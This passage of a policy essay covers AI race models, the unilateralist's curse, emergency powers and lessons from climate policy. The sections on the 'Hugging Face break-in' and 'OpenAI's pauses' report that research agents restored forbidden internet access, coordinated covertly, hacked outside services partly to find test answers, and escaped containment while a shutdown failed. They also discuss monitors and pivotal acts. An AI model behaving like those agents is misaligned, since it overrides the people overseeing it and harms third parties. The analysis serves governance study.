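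*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models an extreme case of this reasoning, in which two players race to deploy AGI, the winner takes nearly everything, and a disaster ruins both players whoever causes it. Each player compares going first with going second. The harm from a disaster counts equally on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. In the model, a worse disaster therefore doesn't slow the race, but it does widen what Tan calls the "suicide region", the set of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it on average.

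Tan thinks that a large enough legal liability, or an agreement to share the winner's prize, could eliminate this region. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, but he argues that liability would still deter developers because they can't know beforehand whether a failure would be small enough for courts to survive.

The cancellation holds only if the other player is already racing and won't stop. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, considers what happens if the other side might stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building AI whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does too. The race becomes a stag hunt once the risk of doom exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from doom. This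 is the break-even formula again, using the racer's own stakes. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, neither side wants to build alone, and an agreement to pause could hold if each side were sure the other would pause too.

Some of the people in the race describe their position in much the same way. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and model why agreement is hard. In their model, if two firms can each see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly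 enough, both may rationally race forever, which makes disaster certain. The same happens when each firm puts too much weight on the possibility that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop.

In their later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. If the danger is high enough relative to profits, two selfish firms will hold each other back without any government. If it is low, they will race, and in between either outcome is possible. A firm that can hide its newest capabilities can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. The possibility of mutual restraint is encouraging, but the firms in the model lose only their future profits in a disaster, so a risk too small to slow them down could still be much larger than the public would accept.

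*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much extra risk racing might create between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a catastrophe destroys everything that every laboratory has at stake, so the laboratories care about avoiding it. Even so, three racing laboratories get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%.

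Gan separates two causes of the difference. Each of the three laboratories counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, because the other two would bear the rest, and each wants to take the commercial prize from the others. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, even with each laboratory still counting only a third of the danger. If each laboratory counted all the danger its speed creates but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33%.

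These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and sets the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research. With a starting risk of 25%, competition for the prize explains less of the gap, though still a large part of it. The 6% isn't the public's preferred risk either, because the common rule reflects only the laboratories' interests, not those of customers who would like better AI sooner or of everyone else who would die.

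More competitors generally make matters worse in these models. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that additional firms shift the industry's resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though each would expect to lose by reaching AGI. This conflicts with the usual view in antitrust policy that more competitors are good for the public, and it could be used to argue for letting a single company control AI. But a monopolist would still keep much of the gain and bear little of the loss from any disaster short of extinction. A common rule for all firms would remove the race without creating a monopoly.

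One firm's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly or not at all. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026 to do little to slow the race. The accord commits its signatories to safety controls and audits, which can lower the risk, but it sets no limit on speed and no penalties. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has asked for rules that would also slow its rivals. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation of frontier models, based on American aviation regulation.

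Executives who say they would prefer a joint pause imply that the industry is taking more risk than they would choose. They might not mean it, because they give up nothing by endorsing a pause they expect never to happen. If they do mean it, their companies are taking too much risk by the executives' own standards.

### One optimist is enough

Firms could also take too much risk even if no profits were at stake. Suppose five developers care only about the common good, and each independently decides whether to release a dangerous model. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases it. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%.

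Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When *N* people can each take a step alone, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly approving it, the chance that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone. In one of their examples, the grazier Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but it took only one who thought it a good idea, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. The curse comes from honest mistakes, unlike the free-driver problem, in which whoever wants the most of a cheap action sets the level for everyone.

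The 41% figure depends on the five developers making their mistakes independently. Frontier developers read much of the same research and hire from the same small group of people, so their judgements probably overlap. If all five always reached the same verdict, the chance of a wrong release would be 10%, the same as for one developer. Sharing test results can help by bringing the judgements closer together and by making each of them more accurate. Agreement alone doesn't make them more accurate, since five companies that rely on the same flawed test will make the same mistake.

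AI also differs from the simple model, in which Bostrom and colleagues assume that a step has the same value whoever takes it. Each company releases its own product, and one may really be safer than another, so the curse is weaker for an ordinary release. It applies better to steps with much the same effect whoever takes them, such as publishing a method for building dangerous systems.

Self-selection may make the unilateralist's curse worse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to take a step only because they earlier judged it a bad idea. A researcher who thinks frontier AI is too dangerous to build is unlikely to be running a company that builds it. Some founders started their companies because they were worried about AI, but they too must have decided that building it was better than staying out.

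Each developer could correct for the curse on its own by asking, when no one else wants to go ahead, what the others know that it doesn't. A majority vote is more reliable. If the five developers make independent mistakes and agree to abide by the majority, at least three must be wrong before a dangerous model is released. The chance of that is about 0.9%, compared with 41% when each acts alone. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

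Giving everyone a veto would produce the opposite error. Suppose the model is safe and valuable, each of the five has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, and any one of them can block it. The chance that somebody blocks it is again 41%. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council each hold such a veto. An international AI body that needed unanimous consent would probably stop many good projects. In this example, a majority vote would keep the chance of each error below 1%.

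Majority voting among developers removes the unilateralist's curse, but the developers would still be biased by their shared interest in going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues consider letting everyone affected vote, as the all-affected principle would require, but leave the question open.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without society's permission have often done much good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether following their advice would have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, probably wouldn't have leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War if he had deferred to a vote of colleagues with access to them. They reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that older societies were perhaps so hostile to independent thought that the curse provided a useful balance. The objection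 is much weaker for a step that could kill everyone, because history includes only mistakes that humanity survived.

### What a planner for everyone would accept

Whether firms take too much risk depends on how much risk a society should accept. The 2% in the break-even example came from invented gains and losses. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) replaces them with values that economists use for income and survival.

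In his main model, a planner must decide whether to use an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time probability of killing everyone. The planner adds up the well-being of all people over time, discounting the future. If total well-being is *U*₀ without AI and *U*₁ with it, the planner accepts any extinction risk below

1 − *U*₀ / *U*₁

Jones sets the value of a year of life at six times a year's consumption, based on American figures of about $250,000 and $40,000.

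The answer then depends heavily on a number called γ (gamma), which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption would add only a limited amount. With γ at 2, the faster growth raises total well-being by only about 5%, which is too little to justify risking everything.

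| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

*Highest extinction risk that the planner accepts, according to Jones.*

The last column shows why the promise of medical progress matters so much to this debate. In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, so the planner will risk many lives now to lengthen the others. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. If γ is 2 or 3, Jones's planner would not accept a 10% extinction risk for any amount of wealth, but would accept it to double the human lifespan.

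However, the planner in Jones's model has to take the gamble now or never. Jones leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. He says that delay may be the best choice until the risk can fall no further, and his limits apply only then. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, so he does not account for the aversion to large disasters that Hansson describes.

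His assumptions about who chooses matter just as much. The planner has no shareholders or rivals, counts everyone equally and gives everyone the same consumption. No company is in that position. Jones points out that real people would disagree. An extra dollar means more to the poor, so they might accept a larger risk for growth than rich people would. A worldwide vote could therefore favour more risk than a cautious billionaire would take. That holds only if the poor would receive the money, which the model assumes but the AI industry does not guarantee.

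Expertise in AI can't settle the value of γ, which is partly a judgement about what makes life worth living. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ended with measuring the risk. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, based on the risks that people accept in everyday life. A 2% chance of extinction would give each person 200 times the risk of death that this limit allows in a year.

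In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) recount Starr's work and argue that AI companies have abandoned this division of labour. They say the companies use talk of an arms race with China to loosen the limits on risk. They consider extinction from AI speculative and worry more about unreliable AI in weapons and public infrastructure, but a company that judges its own risks has the same conflict of interest in both cases.

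## When does urgency justify leaving a decision to a few?

Chauncey Starr wanted technologists to measure a risk and the public to decide whether to accept it. The best argument for leaving decisions about AI to a few people is that there may not be enough time for that process.

An engineer at an AI company who sees a model copying itself onto outside computers might be able to shut it down within a minute. A regulator might need days to understand the problem, and a parliament might need months. Waiting for permission would also be a decision on everyone's behalf, and a worse one. The engineer arguably wrongs no one by acting alone, because almost everybody would have agreed to it in advance, just as airline passengers accept that the pilot will decide how to handle an emergency landing without consulting them.

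Some people extend this reasoning from stopping a model to building one. They argue that if a careless rival is close to building an AI that could take control from humans, a careful company may have to build one first, without waiting for a law or a treaty. The company has much more to prove than the engineer, though both appeal to urgency.

### An asteroid on a known date

Suppose astronomers find that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 400 days, and that a spacecraft needs 390 days to reach it and push it off course. That leaves ten days to decide. If only one space agency has a suitable rocket, its director could reasonably launch it before the world's governments have agreed on a treaty. Five features of the case make this reasonable:

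- The asteroid will arrive before ordinary procedures can produce a decision and a launch.
- Engineers know what to do about it.
- One agency can do it.
- The agency's special authority ends once the asteroid has passed.
- The director must then answer to courts and legislators for what the agency did.

An arrangement like this is an emergency delegation, in which a small body gets the power to act at once, for a limited time, and must answer for it afterwards. The case for it weakens if any of the conditions is missing. If engineers disagreed about which way to push, and a mistake could move the impact from the Pacific to India, Indians would have a strong claim to be heard. If the director could keep the emergency powers permanently, that would create a second danger.

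Urgency depends on how long people have before they must act. With ten years' warning, if the flight took just as long, people would have almost nine years to decide. Even ten days is long enough for a parliament to meet and vote, so the example is a better argument for skipping a treaty than for skipping a legislature. Governments could also decide now, before anyone has found such an asteroid, who should launch and how likely an impact must be to justify a launch, so that the director would be carrying out a public decision.

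### Emergency powers that expire

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) takes as its starting point the Roman Republic's emergency office, the dictatorship. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the consuls, Rome's two chief executives, appoint a dictator with vast military and police powers. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had a reason to resist appointing anyone unless the danger was real. The dictator depended on the Senate for money, could not launch an offensive war, and had to leave office within six months. About ninety dictators held office over three hundred years, and according to Ackerman none overstayed.

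Modern states of emergency have often outlasted their causes. When Ackerman wrote, Israel had been under one since its creation. Israeli law limited each emergency to a year, but a simple majority in parliament could renew it any number of times.

Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, wrote after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and wanted governments to be able to respond to terrorism without making the restrictions permanent. Under his proposal, the executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was sitting, and for two at most if it was not. A simple majority could then extend the emergency by two or three months. Each later two-month extension would need a supermajority of 60%, then 70%, then 80% from then on. The government would therefore need 80% support after seven and a half months at most. Ackerman expects few legislatures to sustain that unless attacks continue, and thinks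 an executive who knows this will use the powers more cautiously from the start.

Anyone who borrows this scheme for AI has to choose carefully which power expires. Suppose a government's order to halt a training run needed Ackerman's rising majorities to stay in force. After about eight months, just over a fifth of legislators could end the halt, and the run would restart. If a company's permission to continue needed those majorities instead, the same fifth could stop the run. Ackerman wanted the special power to lapse by default because he was trying to protect innocent people from detention without the usual evidence. But if a model might cause a catastrophe, continuing to train it should require growing support.

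Ackerman's reasons for emergency powers don't apply neatly to AI either. He thought terrorism did not threaten the survival of Western democracies, and he wanted the powers mainly to reassure a frightened public while the state prevented a second attack. The legal scholars Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet suggested that officials facing a grave crisis might do better to break the law openly and let the public judge them afterwards. Ackerman feared that such lawlessness would spread. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) attacked the fashion for setting aside the ordinary constitution in emergencies.

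In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry questions an assumption behind much of this debate, that people must stop deliberating to act fast. One of her examples is cardiopulmonary resuscitation, which a bystander can start within seconds because other people worked out the steps beforehand and the bystander practised them. A population that has prepared in this way can respond quickly without handing the decision to a single leader. For AI, this suggests asking which choices people must make during a crisis and which they could settle in advance as standing orders.

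### How long do people have?

Forecasts from November 2026 differ by more than a decade. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 by rapidly improving itself.

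These forecasts describe different events, and predicting when AI will gain a capability is different from predicting when it might cause a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, came closer to forecasting the harm itself. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) quotes his personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade. None of these forecasts is like predicting the path of an asteroid with a known orbit, and they are only slightly more like climate targets, whose dates are often decades away.

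Ordinary lawmaking might well be too slow for the shorter forecasts. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for powerful general-purpose models began to apply more than four years later, in August 2025. A law proposed in December 2026 that moved at the same pace would begin to apply in spring 2031. That would be too late if Christiano is right, but about nine years before Erdil's median forecast.

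Legislatures can also act quickly. The United States Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after September 11, though Ackerman treats the repressive laws passed after an attack as a warning about what frightened politicians do. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that public consultation can be fast too. Three years is very little time to build a new international institution, but plenty to decide who may halt a training run and on what evidence.

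Not knowing when superhuman AI will arrive is therefore a reason to write emergency rules early. Someone who accepts Erdil's 20% should want such rules in force by 2028. If superhuman AI doesn't arrive until 2040, legislators will have had twelve years to correct mistakes in the rules. The uncertainty doesn't justify leaving the decisions to companies in the meantime.

Short timelines are also a clearer reason to stop than to go ahead. The engineer who shuts down a runaway model gives everyone more time. A company that trains a more capable model may leave everyone with less time, so it also has to argue that the new model will prevent a danger that would otherwise arrive.

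One such argument comes from computer security. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which advanced AI can help people find and repair security flaws before attackers have equally good tools. If open models soon reach the same level, as OpenAI expects, a long delay could leave hospitals and power grids exposed. This is a good reason to hurry, mainly in getting existing models to defenders. But OpenAI itself asks governments to set security requirements and help pay for the work, so even this deadline doesn't justify letting the company decide alone.

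### Who made it urgent?

Much of the hurry comes from the companies themselves. MacCarthy and Beier trace the pattern to OpenAI's founding in 2015, when its founders feared that Google would neglect safety. Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if powerful AI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to start a company meant to be more careful still. Although each new competitor had a responsible motive, it gave the others another reason to hurry.

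Unlike an agency that asks for emergency powers to stop an asteroid, the AI companies are bringing the danger closer themselves. This weakens their claim to such powers, since people don't usually put whoever caused a danger in charge of it without supervision. It also suggests that the danger could be delayed, which isn't an option with the asteroid. In Gan's model of the race, a common rule gains 51 months, about as long as the EU took to go from proposing its AI Act to having binding duties for the most powerful models.

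But an emergency can require quick action even if people created it, just as a fire brigade doesn't wait to learn who lit a fire. A company that stops racing can't make its rivals stop, and some of them are in other countries. Somebody may therefore need the power to act quickly, though the companies' part in creating the urgency is relevant to who that should be.

In May 2023, the leaders of several AI companies signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) asked whether the signatories really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, they argued, the companies should shut their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments. If not, harms that were already happening deserved more attention.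 Lazar, Howard and Narayanan guessed that most signatories thought runaway AI was a long way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee.

That guess has held up less well than the rest of the argument, since Christiano and Hubinger now speak of a few years or a decade. But the shorter the time, the harder it is to explain why private companies should keep the authority. A government can stop every company on its territory at once, which no company can do, and voters can remove a democratic government.

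The handover is less convincing as a practical plan, because Trump has threatened companies that slow down, and giving his government their models might raise the risk. Wang, in *Democratizing AI Development Cannot Be Our Priority Now*, fears that nationalised AI would become a second nuclear weapon. Wang accepts that the danger is too urgent to open up AI development to many more people for now, but refuses to leave it with "a few rich tech elites" and would prefer a neutral global body of scientists. No such body exists, and founding one would probably take years, so the proposal may need more time than Wang's argument allows. Still, it shows that someone can think the danger is urgent and want to postpone wide participation without concluding that the companies should decide.

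### One decisive act, or a process shared by many

The boldest version of the urgency argument leaves humanity's survival to a single AI team. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on catastrophic AI risk, thinks that once several groups can build artificial general intelligence, one of them will soon build one that kills everyone, so the first team with a safe system would have to prevent this with a "pivotal act", a single action big enough to change humanity's course. His deliberately frightening example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. He sees no gentler option, because anything powerful enough to stop every other project would also be dangerous.

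The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that such systems could cause extinction and that someone would probably build an unsafe one if the world allowed it. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he denies that the first successful team must therefore attack the others. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising AI abilities before it reaches general intelligence. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they can help to regulate the technology.

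Critch also thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A team that intends to destroy its rivals' hardware has to hire people who can tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. Rivals who hear of the plan will fear for their property and safety, and race harder. If the team gets a powerful system, the team will feel pressure to use it before anyone can respond, and the system might itself be deceptive. Critch accepts that humanity should have some means of disabling runaway AI hardware in an emergency, but objects to AI companies planning to build and use it.

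Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) proposes replacing the single act with a process in which many states and companies each do a part. Its example is an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and devices in many countries that could shut down computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another critic complained that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that calling something the UN's job does no good if nobody can persuade the UN to care.

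Yudkowsky is right that a shared process could involve force, as any enforceable law does, but states that act under an agreement can limit one another. A single team with the world's most powerful AI would face no such limits. It would have to be certain that its own system was safe, and nobody could make it give up its power or explain itself afterwards. Gross and Tushnet would let officials break the law and face judgment later, but that works only if the judges still have more power than the officials, which would no longer be true after a pivotal act.

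The remaining disagreement is about whether institutions respond to evidence. Their record since 2022 is mixed. Some legislatures have passed laws for frontier developers, and a break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026 led to a Senate investigation, but Congress has still not required safety tests. Someone who expects catastrophe within three years could reasonably find this too slow, though it is hard to see how slow institutions would make one laboratory's secret plan safer.

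### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in is the closest frontier AI has come so far to a real emergency, and its dates show which decisions were urgent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins its account in May, when the company was training research models it did not plan to release. The company intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. On May 12 one of them left a note for others on a shared server, and on May 26 one reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this behaviour in late May.

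In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders who handled the outage did not know what the internal team had seen. Security staff rebuilt the server, and tests of the models' hacking ability resumed. But by July 8 the agents had restored their message board and internet access. On July 11 and 12 they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, partly to find answers to their test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services.

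Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in the next day and said so publicly on July 21.

The agents took two days to get from leaked passwords to control of Hugging Face's servers, which is too little time for any legislature to vote. But at least seven weeks passed between the first signs that OpenAI's staff noticed and the alert that led to action. OpenAI already used monitors to read its models' written reasoning during many other training runs, but it did not use them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The company clarified three points only after the incident: when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

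None of these rules depended on knowing what the agents would do. A regulator could have required monitoring for all tests in which a model uses tools, perhaps a year earlier. Monitoring takes considerable computing power, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of the amount used to run the monitored models. Outsiders can help decide how much computing power to devote to lowering a risk they face, and nobody had to make that decision overnight.

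Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the nonprofit METR, which investigated the incident, wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and doubted that another warning this clear would come in time. Others may find that too gloomy, because some agents refused to take part and OpenAI eventually stopped the rest. MacCarthy and Beier conclude that rules covering only releases would have missed the harm, because it occurred before the company had released the model to anyone.

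### OpenAI's pauses

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold.

The slowing of Astra that month, by contrast, followed an existing rule. On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, so it slowed development until the right safeguards were in place, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had required this since at least April 2025. Because the company had written the rule when it had plenty of time, it could apply it as soon as the evidence appeared.

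A third case shows why a rule also needs systems that can carry it out. In August OpenAI told staff to pause an activity within 30 minutes of the most serious alerts unless they could show the alert was false. On September 20 one of its research models got out of its restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). By November, OpenAI reported that it kept frontier training off the live internet and could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

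| Decision | Time it took | What someone could have settled beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on the first signs of trouble | At least seven weeks, May to July | When staff must report odd behaviour, and to whom |
| Stopping the September run | More than two and a half hours | Who may stop a run, and regular tests of the shutdown |
| Slowing Astra | Under a rule at least sixteen months old | OpenAI had settled it |
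| Ending the September pause | Eleven days | What evidence is enough to restart, and who judges it |
| Telling Australia that an agent had bypassed restrictions on a government site | June to September | A deadline for notifying victims |

Stopping a run is the only decision in the table that someone has to make within minutes, so it makes sense to leave it to the staff on duty. A mistaken stop wastes some computing time, but the company can reverse it. Restarting is less urgent and more dangerous. OpenAI resumed its paused work on October 1, and no law required it to get outside approval.

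The companies also disagreed about how to respond to the danger, whereas engineers facing an asteroid would at least agree on whether to launch. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts that OpenAI paused in August, while Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that would require a pause. Both may have been right about their own models, but the public had to rely on each company's description of its own safeguards.

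OpenAI also could not slow the industry by itself. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but that agreement looked difficult. TechSpot adds that Altman's support for slowing down had already helped provoke an antitrust lawsuit. A small body can stop work in its own laboratory in an emergency, but stopping the whole industry requires one or more governments.

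Companies do answer for some of what they did, and OpenAI has volunteered more than many firms would. It published a technical report about five weeks after its July disclosure, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation the same day. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new reporting process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

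Outsiders still depend on the company for access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators need the models themselves, complete transcripts, and interviews with staff. In September, Not For Private Gain saw early signs that OpenAI's nonprofit foundation was overseeing the business less than the restructuring agreements intended, and that it might lack the staff and access to do more. The group concedes that much of the relevant information is not public. The companies' authority over these decisions also has no end date, unlike a Roman dictator's term.

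### Is the talk of catastrophe self-serving?

Some critics think companies emphasise catastrophe because it helps them keep control. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this charge in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published in April by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead point to a much larger future danger, which makes discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms seem small and lets executives suggest that only the makers of AI can control it.

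Kayser-Bril's best evidence is from 2023. In March, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but according to Kayser-Bril none of them observed it. In September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the industry's warning about extinction and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

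This shows that the warnings helped the companies, but not that the companies issued them for that reason. Kayser-Bril presents the motive partly as a guess. The final AI Act also counts against him, because it contains the strongest public powers over frontier models now in force. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules and has backed four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. A company can ask for regulation in order to shape it, so these requests don't prove good faith, but they are hard to reconcile with a wish to avoid regulation altogether.

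Kayser-Bril also wrote that executives relied more on images from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers without any person telling them to. The break-in came nowhere near causing extinction, but it makes the danger harder to dismiss as a marketing story.

Companies can benefit from giving a warning even when it is true, so a better test of their sincerity is whether they accept limits that they cannot lift alone. The 2023 moratorium failed this test, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 don't meet it either, because the company chose when each would end.

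## How well does the comparison with climate change hold?

Governments have spent more than thirty years trying to limit industries that profit from endangering the whole planet. People who want public control over AI risk therefore often look to climate policy for guidance, but they draw different lessons from it.

### Patience, pressure and power

In a 2023 essay, *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, Steve Newman argues for a long-term approach. In 1975 solar panels cost about 400 times as much as they did in 2023, and oil and car companies firmly opposed serious action. Over the following decades, engineers made clean technology cheap while campaigners built organisations and got to know politicians. When Congress was ready to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on clean energy in 2022, those organisations could supply well-designed provisions. Newman wants people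 who worry about AI to start building similar organisations now, even before they know which rules to ask for.

Newman's advice rested partly on his forecast that AI's disruptions over the next few years would resemble problems society already knew how to handle, and that the serious risks would come later. That forecast looks less reliable since the Hugging Face break-in, and a campaign that takes decades would be too slow if Christiano is right about the next three years. Still, having organisations and draft laws ready matters even more if a crisis may come soon.

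*Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), written by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, warns against counting on a crisis to force governments to act. Many climate campaigners privately believed that a big enough disaster would do so, but neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to action in proportion to the problem. The author expects the break-in to follow the same course, in which people are shocked, others reply that OpenAI had deliberately switched the guardrails off for a test, and attention fades unless a popular movement keeps up the pressure.

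The same essay describes how Western campaigners long dismissed China as a wrecker of climate talks. China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable power than all other countries combined. This is a reason not to treat Chinese cooperation on AI as impossible, an assumption that suits American companies hoping to avoid strict rules at home. But it doesn't show that China would keep an agreement on AI, and China is still by far the largest emitter.

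Dahlgren argues in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* that both problems now lack political will more than technical solutions. She quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who says researchers know of about 40 measures, none of them especially hard, that would probably remove much of the danger from AIs with harmful goals. If he is right, giving companies more time and freedom won't help much unless somebody makes them adopt the measures. But this is one researcher's judgement, and it is hard to check because, as Chatonsky (2026) points out in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, nobody can reliably verify that a highly capable system shares its makers' aims.

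In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman accuses his own side, the political left, of treating AI as the right once treated global warming. Climate deniers first said the planet wasn't warming, then that people weren't the cause, then that the damage would be mild, and finally that preventing it would cost too much. Sceptics of AI said it was only autocomplete, then that it would never reason, then that no serious business would use it, and then that the whole industry was a bubble.

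Bregman is right that these predictions about AI's abilities have failed, but his comparison skips a step. In 2006 Al Gore showed audiences a graph of rising carbon dioxide, the gas that causes the warming. Bregman's graph shows that the longest programming tasks AI can complete on its own have grown from ones that would take a skilled person about 30 seconds in 2022 to ones that would take 12 hours in 2026. These figures measure ability, and a person can accept all of them and still doubt that AI will escape human control.

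Bregman opposes a moratorium because companies would move their data centres from California to Texas, and from Texas to Abu Dhabi. He wants more AI experts in government, treaties like those on nuclear weapons, and more data centres in democracies. Yet he notes that only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic need. Governments that control the supply of these machines could limit data centres in Abu Dhabi too, so his own evidence makes an enforceable limit look more practical than he suggests.

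Despite their differences, none of these writers wants to leave the decision to the companies. Bregman is glad that Anthropic voluntarily withheld Mythos from the public because of the model's hacking abilities, but adds that "conscience is not a policy".

### Eight features compared

A difference between AI and climate change can weaken the analogy without bearing on who should decide about AI risk. The table lists eight features on which people often compare the two.

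| Feature | Climate change | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Billions of emitters | A handful of leading laboratories |
| Speed | Decades | Months or years |
| Measurement | Temperatures and gas concentrations | Test scores, but no agreed measure of danger |
| Onset of harm | Mostly gradual, with various tipping points | Gradual for many harms, possibly sudden for loss of control |
| Reversibility | Slow and incomplete | None after extinction |
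| Expert agreement | Strong on the cause | Weak on the size of the risk |
| Benefits | Large, and increasingly available from clean energy | Large, with no safer product that is sure to win on price |
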